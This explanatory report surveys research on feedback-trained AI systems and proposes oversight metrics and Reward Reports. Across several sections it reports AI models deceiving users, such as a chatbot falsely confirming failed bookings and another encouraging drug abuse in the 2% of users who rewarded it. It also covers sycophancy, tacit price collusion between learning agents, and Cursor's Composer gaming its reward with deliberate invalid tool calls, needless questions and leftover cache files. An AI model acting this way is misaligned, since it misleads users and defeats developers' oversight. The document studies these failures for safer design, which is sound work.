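The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting its users' tastes toward the content it offered. Judged by their original tastes, that content had no value to them. The penalty mostly fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that would matter to a commercial platform.

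Developers cannot observe users' true preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from logs of past choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst one, the unpenalised long-horizon system, estimating that its three scores totalled 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. The researchers also deliberately made some tastes easier to serve than others in the simulation, so that a recommender could gain by changing users' tastes. These studies are convincing evidence that ordinary algorithms find such incentives when they exist, but field data are needed to show how often they exist and how large they are.

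### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can earn reward by manipulating users without planning far ahead, because a user may reward a harmful reply immediately. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings came from language models simulating users in conversations of only one or two turns. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and its booking tool failed. The simulated users could not see the error and gave honest reports of it low ratings, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

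In a setting modelled on therapy, the researchers had only 2% of users reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug abuse. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A sycophancy test, which OpenAI lacked in April 2025, would probably have caught a model that flattered everyone, but it could easily miss one that flatters only 2% of users.

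The remedies were disappointing. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely changed the behaviour but improved the test scores. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot began talking users out of booking at all instead of lying to them, which was harder to spot.

All the users were simulated, and the descriptions of the susceptible ones hinted that they were gullible. The targeting continued when the researchers removed those hints, and harmful behaviour also emerged in other models of up to 27 billion parameters. It is not known how many real users give ratings of this kind, or about what.

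In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of competition rather than approval. They had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people, then trained each model on the versions the audience preferred. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement, though the underlying rates are less dramatic.

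| Harmful content after training on audience choices and comments | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

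The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's result on the social media task. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter while its engagement rose. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models and the two training methods that El and Zou tried, though most of the changes were a few points or less. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material.

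El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms that the simulated audience was a tolerable guide to what sells, but it does not show that the small rise in false claims persuaded anyone.

### Where sycophancy enters

Most chatbots learn from human ratings through an intermediate step. Raters compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot then trains to score well with the reward model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees earns d more reward than every reply that corrects the user, and b measures how hard training pushes towards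 reward. Then

$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = e^{bd} \times \text{odds of agreeing before}$$

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before reinforcement learning, and the reward model scores agreement half a point higher than correction (d = 0.5). Training then raises agreement to 41% if the strength of optimisation, b, is 1, and to 66% if b is 3. If correction scores half a point higher instead, training with b at 3 lowers agreement to 9%. Training amplifies whichever response the reward model scores higher, so it makes the chatbot agree with false beliefs more often only if the reward model already scores agreement above correction.

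To measure how often reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken user belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the formula predicts. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, as users do when they give a thumbs-up, because people who hold a misconception will tend to reward a reply that shares it.

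Human raters tended to prefer chatbot replies that agreed with the user, but the strength of that preference varied with who was rating and what the user had said. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in three collections of human ratings. In Anthropic's collection, it was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of replies, and 1.5 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. But when users made unsound moral claims about other people, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points,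 while raters in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Shapira and colleagues planted false beliefs and scored the replies with reward models, while the Meta team looked at what people chose in ordinary conversations. The two findings would be compatible if a reward model trained mostly on cases where agreement was deserved still learned that agreement is good in general, which may happen. Either way, it matters a good deal who rates the replies and what they are asked to judge.

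Many developers now use a language model instead of people to judge replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the instructions told the judge to reward replies that avoid correcting the user. A small model trained with these grading instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite of each value. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they expected problems, and another 20 chosen at random had effects in both directions.

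The largest effect in the Meta study came from placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, without any training. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were synthetic. Even so, this is control feedback, and a company that froze its model's parameters to prevent sycophancy could bring some of it back by turning on memory.

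### Effects on people who use chatbots

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. The most common severe problem, potential distortion of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of the flagged conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, with instructions on when to send them, and users returned for more.

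These mostly measure potential effects, because a transcript seldom shows what a person did afterwards. A few transcripts show users acting on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, or sending messages it had drafted and regretting it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how those people would have fared with a friend's advice or a search engine.

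The ratings are more troubling for a system that learns from its users. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations are not typical users, but a developer would train on their ratings. Moderate and severe cases also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though a change in who leaves feedback could explain it.

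*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with chatbots that either took their side readily or did not. Those who used the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. The experiments measured intentions soon after a conversation, so they don't show whether friendships suffer over a year.

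### Trials in live feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter from February 2023. About 800 users judged posts from their own algorithmic feed and posts they would have seen in a newest-first feed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political posts left them feeling worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the newest-first ones. When the researchers re-sorted the posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the feed leaned more towards each user's own side.

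This is good evidence that engagement ranking promotes material people do not want. But it covers only immediate reactions to single posts, so the next step is to change the feed and test whether people's attitudes change.

Outside academics and Meta tested changes to users' feeds around the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom got a newest-first feed for three months. Users with that feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. In a companion study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook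 are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut people's exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with about 1,250 users of X during the 2024 US campaign. The users installed a browser extension that, for ten days, used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms, and moved them down the feed for some users and up for others. Moving the posts down made feelings towards the opposing party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made feelings about two points colder. The change is small in absolute terms, but similar in size to the average change in the United States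 over about three years.

The treatments explain much of the difference. Piccardi and colleagues changed the one part of the feed most likely to affect hostility, then measured hostility. A newest-first feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook some of the effects could have cancelled out, since users saw less incivility but more politics. The comparison feed also mattered. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in its standard feed, so the experiment compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that was showing less misinformation than usual.

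Whether users switch to or from an algorithmic feed may matter most. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from newest-first to the algorithm took more conservative positions on several issues, but people who moved the other way did not shift in the opposite direction. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Hostility between the parties did not change with either switch. The Facebook and Instagram trials took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years, so they could have found no effect even if it had influenced those people earlier. Reversing a bad update may therefore not reverse its effects on users.

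None of these trials isolates the effect of reinforcement learning or a long horizon. They also change the feed only for individual participants, not for the whole platform. A participant with a newest-first feed still reads posts by people who write them so that the algorithm will rank them highly. The exogenous feedback that could affect everybody is therefore the same in both groups, and comparing the groups cannot detect it.

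### Prices that algorithms learn

Pricing software can harm people without changing what they want. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. With two sellers, profits typically ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The programs had learned that undercutting was unprofitable. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds.

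That learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far more than a shop could afford at real prices, although a vendor could do much of it in simulation beforehand. Abada and Lambin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that high prices can also occur because programs explore too little to discover that a lower price would earn more. Customers pay the same in either case, but better exploration would fix the second problem and might not affect the first.

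The best-known field evidence is from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues, had no list of the stations that used the software, so it inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted but rose by 28% if both did, according to the 2020 version of the paper. The rise took about a year to appear, which is consistent with software gradually learning not to undercut. The study did not examine the software itself, so it cannot confirm that learning was the cause. Still, better forecasting alone is a hard way to explain why margins rose only when both rivals adopted.

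Language models seem to need much less practice to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market, and pairs of agents quickly settled above the competitive price. Their instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes in the wording moved the price up or down. Rental housing raises a different problem, because competing landlords may use the same company's software. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that landlords who used such software followed demand more closely, cutting rents in bad times and raising them in good ones. They also found that rents were higher where more landlords had adopted it. If competing landlords use the same program, that could happen without any algorithm learning to punish price cuts.

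### Which changes count as harm

A false booking confirmation or an invented product feature is wrong on almost any view, and so is a price that stays high because no seller dares to undercut. Changes in what people want are harder to judge. Krueger and colleagues note that a system can change its own data for the better, as a collision alarm does when it reduces crashes. People also change their minds because of good arguments, and few would want a recommender to prevent that.

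Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender's policy as exploiting user tampering if it would have chosen differently in a world where its choices did not affect the user's later preferences. The definition is precise and can be tested in a simulation. It also covers a music app that plays an easy string quartet this week because the listener may then enjoy a difficult one next month, which many listeners would call a good recommendation.

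Carroll and colleagues instead measure how far people's preferences end up from a baseline. One baseline is their initial preferences, but a system that preserved these perfectly would keep a fifteen-year-old's taste in films from ever changing. The other is the preferences people would develop if the feed showed them random items, which the paper offers as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. But nobody actually uses a random feed, and this test can't distinguish teaching from propaganda, since both move preferences away from the baseline. They treat departures from the baseline as a reason to look more closely, which is a reasonable use of the measure.

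Sharma and colleagues ask whether people's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgements and actions fit their own values. By this standard, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they use satellite navigation has lost a skill but no power over their life, and deferring to advice is not harmful in itself. The standard separates many cases sensibly, but it depends on knowing which values are a person's own, and a persuasive system might have changed those values.

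Users also disagree about flattery from chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many people found the flattery irritating, and some described their need for it as an addiction. Others, who were dealing with trauma or isolation, had sought affirmation and said that it helped. People who post about sycophancy are not a random sample, but a rule that removed all affirmation would take something from users who value it.

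Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that more data would not settle which of a person's preferences a system should serve. They let the reward function depend on the person's current preferences, which the system's actions can change. Suppose an app's reader values a news story at 5 and a puzzle at 2, but after a month of puzzles would value a puzzle at 8 and a news story at 1. The app should show news if it uses the reader's initial preferences, but puzzles if it uses the preferences that each choice leads to, since 8 is more than 5. Both calculations are correct, so the designer has to decide which preferences to use.

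The paper compares eight ways of making that decision. Each either leaves the system a reason to influence people in ways they would object to, or is so cautious that it rules out influence they would welcome. The most careful option allows a change only if it is an improvement by the standards of every version of the person. This would stop the app from turning a news reader into a puzzle addict, but also stop a health app from helping a smoker who does not yet want to quit.

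## Choosing what the system optimises, observes and plans for

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a political feed gained from provoking its users only when sessions were longer. That incentive came from a decision a designer makes before training starts. Such decisions make up the system's *specification*, which covers the actions it can take, what it observes, what earns reward and how far ahead it plans. In a 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues identify four design decisions and link each to a risk.

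| Decision | Risk | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | Inappropriate flow of information | Data about people reaches someone who should not have it |
| What earns reward | Reward hacking | The system earns reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose |
| What information to leave out | Regulatory capture | Public authorities start to serve the company they oversee |
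| Whether several agents learn together | Goodhart's law | A measure stops being reliable once others respond to it |

The four decisions make a useful checklist, but the pairings are looser than the table suggests.

### How far ahead a car should plan

A self-driving car that plans only one second ahead will brake too late. At 50 km/h, a gentle stop takes about seven seconds. With a one-second horizon, the car ignores the penalty for running a stop sign until the sign is 14 metres away, and stopping in that distance takes nearly emergency braking. Gilbert and colleagues point out that this wears out the brakes and makes nearby drivers react defensively. With a very long horizon, the car might drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for a congested junction miles ahead, and cause road rage or an accident behind it.

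Driving combines split-second reactions, overtaking that takes several seconds and routes that take an hour, so no single planning horizon suits it. The designer has to decide which of these the system should learn.

Gilbert and colleagues worry that longer planning horizons will also require information to move in unexpected ways. They draw on Helen Nissenbaum, who judges privacy by whether information moves in a way that suits the setting it came from. A fleet that plans traffic across a whole city might need data on where each passenger is going and when they usually come home. But a car that brakes late or crawls along doesn't raise this problem, because it drives badly using information that any car has. An advertising system that plans no further than the next click can collect far more about people than a car that plans an hour's drive from a map. Designers should therefore decide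 what data a system may use separately from how far ahead it plans.

### What counts as reward in a video app

Suppose the video app earns reward for total watch-time, including videos that play automatically. At bedtime it can show comedy, which the user watches for 20 minutes before closing the app. Or it can show a video of rain, which the user watches for 10 minutes before falling asleep, and the app keeps playing for another three hours. The rain earns 190 minutes and the comedy 20, so the app learns to show rain at night. The user may well like the rain, but the three hours that played while they slept do not measure how much.

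Designers use stand-ins such as watch-time because they cannot measure enjoyment directly. Engineers can look for reward hacking with an *ablation study*, in which they remove one part of the reward and see how the policy changes. With watch-time, they could stop counting minutes that play long after the user last touched the screen. If the app then shows less rain, those minutes were the reason it showed so much.

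Designers cannot use an ablation study to determine which reward is right. Gilbert and colleagues ask them whether their work is more like building a dishwasher or teaching a child to wash dishes. A dishwasher replaces the task with something a machine can do, and people rearrange the kitchen around it, while a child learns the task as it already exists. A video app is closer to the dishwasher because it changes how people watch.

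This is the strongest of the four pairings, though the reward is seldom the only cause. If the app's horizon covered only the current video, most of the minutes after the user fell asleep would not count towards the choice of rain. Gilbert and colleagues expect a longer horizon to make hacking worse. For example, a recommender could learn to recognise when someone is about to leave and show whatever keeps them there, so that they watch out of compulsion rather than for entertainment.

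### What a car leaves out

Leaving information out can make training cheaper and more reliable. A car could track pedestrians' eyes to predict who is about to step into the road, or it could keep a standard distance from everyone, which is cruder but much easier to learn. Tesla made this kind of choice when it based its Autopilot software on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses radar and laser sensors. Tesla claimed its cameras were at least as good as human eyesight and made the engineering simpler. Gilbert and colleagues object that the company did not document how the change affected, for example, the distance its cars keep from other vehicles.

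They use the four-way stop, where people settle who goes first with glances, gestures and horns, to explain how omitting information can lead to regulatory capture. If a fleet's cars respond only to the distance of other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists lose a way to communicate with them. Once that fleet dominates a city's traffic, the city may find it easier to change the junctions, or how pedestrians behave, than to change the cars. Andrew Ng, then on the board of a self-driving company, suggested working with government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate". Jaywalking is a precedent, since pedestrians largely gave up the streets when cars arrived.

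In this story, the fleet's power over the city comes mostly from its size. A start-up with ten cars that ignore hand signals has a safety problem but no influence over the city. A dominant fleet that understood every gesture could still get what it wanted from the city, perhaps more easily, because it would know more about the traffic than the city did.

Leaving information out can also protect people. A car that tracks pedestrians' eyes records where strangers are looking, which is the sort of information flow that Gilbert and colleagues warn about. For each signal, a designer has to ask who would be harmed by collecting it or by leaving it out.

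### Several learners on one grid

Suppose 100,000 homes have batteries that charge at 5 kilowatts, and each battery's software learns to charge in the hour when electricity is usually cheapest. The first few batteries to do this save their owners money. When all of them charge at 2 a.m., they add 500 megawatts of demand and the hour stops being cheap. If they all then switch to 3 a.m., the peak moves with them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because a low price was a good sign of spare power until all the batteries responded to it.

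Designers can train agents to anticipate one another, which might prevent such a stampede. But the agents may then react to each other faster than any person can intervene. Trading algorithms did this in the "flash crash" of 2010, briefly wiping a trillion dollars off the market.

The main grid example in the white paper fits Goodhart's law less well. In 2016, extreme weather and low output from wind farms left South Australia short of power. The system automatically tried to draw more from neighbouring Victoria. This overloaded the line between the two states, cut South Australia off and blacked out its grid. The market's rules were ambiguous about abnormal conditions, and communication between operators and generators failed. All of this could have happened without a learning system or a gamed measure. Goodhart's law also doesn't require several learners, since watch-time stopped measuring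 enjoyment in an app with only one.

Having several learners adds a problem because each one's surroundings keep changing as the others learn, as happened with the pricing programs that learned not to undercut each other. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to compare such systems with conventional ones, limit how far losses can spread, and specify the simulated conditions so that regulators can check the learned behaviour. They concede that existing theory cannot yet fully describe how agents will adapt to one another. For a grid, limiting the spread of losses is probably the most valuable of these measures, because a cap on how many batteries can charge at once works even if nobody has predicted what their software will learn.

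### How Cursor trained on its users' reactions

Cursor described a real case of these choices in March 2026. SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Cursor is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Jackson and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes) from people's work with the current version of the model. It turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters, and runs coding tests on the new version. If performance hasn't dropped significantly, Cursor releases the new version and starts again. The speed matters because training works best on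 reactions to the latest version. Training on older reactions makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two measures may also be close to the reward, which would make them weak evidence, like the thumbs-up results in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o. Outsiders cannot easily check how close they are. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano would not describe the reward for the main training of Composer 2, the next version. He said only that live training uses signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the result.

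Composer hacked its reward in at least two ways. The first involved *tool calls*, the commands an agent issues to, for example, open a file. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task that Composer would complete 30% of the time, an attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call in effect earns 0. Training discouraged attempts at hard tasks but not broken calls, so broken calls became more common. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how Cursor found the problem.

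Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. A good programmer asks when instructions are unclear, but Composer lost no reward for asking too often. Without a correction, it would have edited code far less often. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

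An earlier Cursor product rewarded restraint on purpose. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

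$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets more reward by suggesting nothing whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, so Tab had mostly dropped suggestions that users didn't want. A reward of zero for doing nothing suits a tool that interrupts people, but it doesn't suit a tool that people have asked to do a task.

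### Whether real users expose hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since a model can exploit any stage from data collection to the reward formula. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to do and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack helps expose a flaw in the system.

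This argument has some merit, because programmers often find out quickly whether code runs. Cassano also told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and will use tricks there to earn more reward. Training on real use removes the difference between simulation and real use.

Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. If it does, raising the reward improves the model by definition. But reward hacking happens when the reward misses something users want, and the argument does not apply in that case. Needless questions may have annoyed many users, but the reward did not penalise Composer for them, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring.

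Engineers can catch hacking in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that had to rebuild features deleted from a program. In one task, the model recovered a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both hacks with automated monitoring tools, and it used some form of monitoring in every case where it explains how it found a hack.

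Users can object only to faults they notice. An edit with a security hole may work well and stay in the code for years, which would count as a success if the reward favoured edits that last. The simulated users who received false booking confirmations had no way to notice the error either. Cursor's claim is most convincing for faults that users notice soon after an edit. Users also have to deal with the faults they discover, whereas a failed simulation mainly wastes computing time.

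### Measures kept out of the reward

An *oversight metric* is a measure that developers monitor for signs of harm but leave out of the reward. Composer's editing rate served as one when it revealed the needless questions. Gilbert and colleagues call for extensive measurements of this kind, and developers can record which ones they chose in a regularly revised report.

One way to choose measures is to ask how the system could earn more reward without serving its purpose, then track something that would change if it did. For the sleeping viewer, this could be the share of minutes that play long after the last touch. A single measure may catch only one kind of failure. A low editing rate can reveal an agent that avoids work, but not one that rewrites code when the user only asked a question. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate test for such over-eager editing,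 along with tests of how the agent handles ambiguous requests and interruptions.

The data should also come from a different source than the reward. Averages can hide serious harm to a few people, as with the chatbot that gave harmful advice to only 2% of its simulated users, so developers need to examine groups of users separately. At least one metric should cover months of use because some effects take that long to appear.

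These measures stay out of the reward because a system can learn to change the number without fixing the problem behind it. If Cursor rewarded Composer for editing more often, Composer could make trivial edits. The editing rate would look healthy but would no longer show whether Composer was doing useful work. Cursor's actual correction probably also made the editing rate somewhat less informative, since it changed the reward to stabilise the same behaviour. Tests of over-eager editing and code quality mattered more afterwards.

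Cursor also penalised Composer 2 for leaving items unfinished on its to-do lists. An agent can avoid that penalty by doing the work, but also by marking items as done before they are or by never making a list. The number of unfinished items therefore stopped being a useful warning sign once it affected the reward.

Sometimes that loss is worth accepting, since it would make no sense to leave a known fault unpenalised just to keep a way of measuring it. The developer then needs another way to measure the fault, such as having people read a random sample of sessions.

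A metric can also lose value without being part of the reward. A five-hour cycle produces up to 33 checkpoints a week, and if a company releases only those that pass a test, it will gradually select for models that pass it, whatever their other faults. Metrics are useful only if they affect decisions, so developers should expect theirs to lose value over time and keep a few in reserve.

### Immediate reactions, lasting results and surveys

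Developers can base a reward on immediate reactions, on signs of lasting value, or on what people say when asked.

| Type of reward | Coding agent | Video app | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term signal | User accepts an edit | User finishes a video | Misses later regret |
| Long-term proxy | Edit is still in use next month | User still opens the app next month | Hard to trace to one action |
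| Survey | User rates the finished work | User says the time was well spent | Few people answer |

Short-term signals are popular because they are plentiful and each can be tied to a particular action. Cursor's Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. But short-term signals can miss later problems, such as when a programmer accepts a suggestion immediately and spends the next day undoing it.

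Long-term proxies, such as whether someone still uses the video app after a month, come closer to what people value. But by then the person has seen hundreds of videos, and it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Cassano describes the same problem within a single coding task, where a longer run makes it harder to tell which steps deserve credit. People may also keep using an app out of habit, and a longer horizon increases the reward the system can get by changing its users.

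Surveys ask people directly, and their results can differ from those of clicks, as the Twitter audit showed. But surveys yield far fewer data points. Suppose 1,000 people a week answer a survey and 70% are satisfied. If the developer releases 33 versions that week, each gets about 30 answers, and the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. This is too imprecise to compare two versions, let alone two replies. A developer could train a model to predict survey answers and use the predictions as the reward, but the system might then learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

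For a system that updates often, the most practical arrangement is to train on short-term signals, correct them with long-term results as these arrive, and use surveys mainly for oversight. The drawback is that the system never directly optimises what people say they value. A developer who wants it to do so can train on the answers to one survey question and keep the answers to another out of training.

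### Who should choose

Gilbert and colleagues argue that setting a reward often amounts to making public policy. Cities now repair potholes with public money, tolerate road rage and prosecute manslaughter. A fleet operator's reward could put all three on a single numerical scale, so that enough fuel savings would make up for a certain amount of danger. People can normally contest such trade-offs through boycotts, zoning laws and elections. Gilbert and colleagues object to letting engineers work out the trade-offs from data, because politics exists partly to decide what counts as a good outcome.

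The same question arises with electricity. An algorithm that can shift power between users could give poorer households cheaper energy, or cut them off at busy times. Either might count as efficient, depending on the reward.

The claim is too broad for many products. Few people would want a public hearing on whether Tab should show suggestions with a 20% chance of acceptance. Public bodies also lack the staff to review a reward that changes several times a week, and they have interests of their own. A government that could set a news feed's reward could use it to hide criticism. Users who dislike a code editor can switch to another, which gives its maker some reason to listen to them.

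The case for a public decision is strongest where a system affects people who have no practical way to avoid it. Pedestrians cannot opt out of a fleet's driving, and most households cannot choose another grid. With Tab, the company could instead let each user set the threshold. In a video app, users and creators should have a say, and so should parents, since the viewer may be a child.

Even in a code editor, users may have less choice than they seem to. Cursor's users supplied the reactions, but the company chose the reward and kept its details private. Cursor also used trillions of tokens of its data to help train Grok 4.5, a general model meant for finance and legal work as well as programming. The data included records of how people worked with their code. Users who were happy to help improve a code editor might have wanted a say in whether their data was used to train a general model.

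For roads and grids, public authorities can set limits that no amount of reward may override and choose some of the oversight metrics, with advice from engineers and the people affected. They do not need to write the reward themselves. For example, an energy regulator could forbid an algorithm from cutting off power to anyone who depends on medical equipment at home, and leave the discount factor to the engineers.

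## Writing a Reward Report and keeping it current

Cursor corrected Composer's reward at least twice after the model had learned to exploit it. Outside evaluators would want to know which behavior earned reward before and after each correction, and what Cursor expected the correction to do. Most documents that developers publish about AI systems leave this out.

### What model cards leave out

A *datasheet* describes a dataset's origin, contents, intended uses and limitations. A *model card* gives one trained model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. A *system card* covers a whole product, which may combine several models with filters and instructions. Developers usually fill in datasheets and model cards when they finish the data or the model. Nathan Lambert, who helped design the Reward Report, points out in his Hugging Face lesson *Brief introduction to RL documentation*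 that the model then goes into a changing product while its card stays the same.

Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why publishing a new model card with every version is not enough. Effects build up over successive updates, so a later version can undo what the developer did to limit harm in an earlier one. Model cards also omit why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, and what evidence would change their minds. And the interface that people outside the company use can stay the same while the model behind it changes. In *Silent Updates*, a survey of what AI providers disclose about changes after release, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

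Better model cards could address the build-up of effects by comparing each version with earlier ones, and the unchanging interface by giving each version a number that users can look up. The designers' reasoning is harder to add, because test results don't show what they believed. A 3% rise in watch-time could be a success or a warning, depending on why the designers thought people would watch more. A Reward Report mainly adds a record of these beliefs, so that someone can check them later.

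### The six parts

A Reward Report opens with *system details*: who runs the system, who wrote the report, how to contact them, and the dates when the reward it describes was in force. The dates let a reader connect a rise in complaints in May with a change to the reward in April. A launch year and a press office are a poor answer, though the example report on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, lists the press office as its contact.

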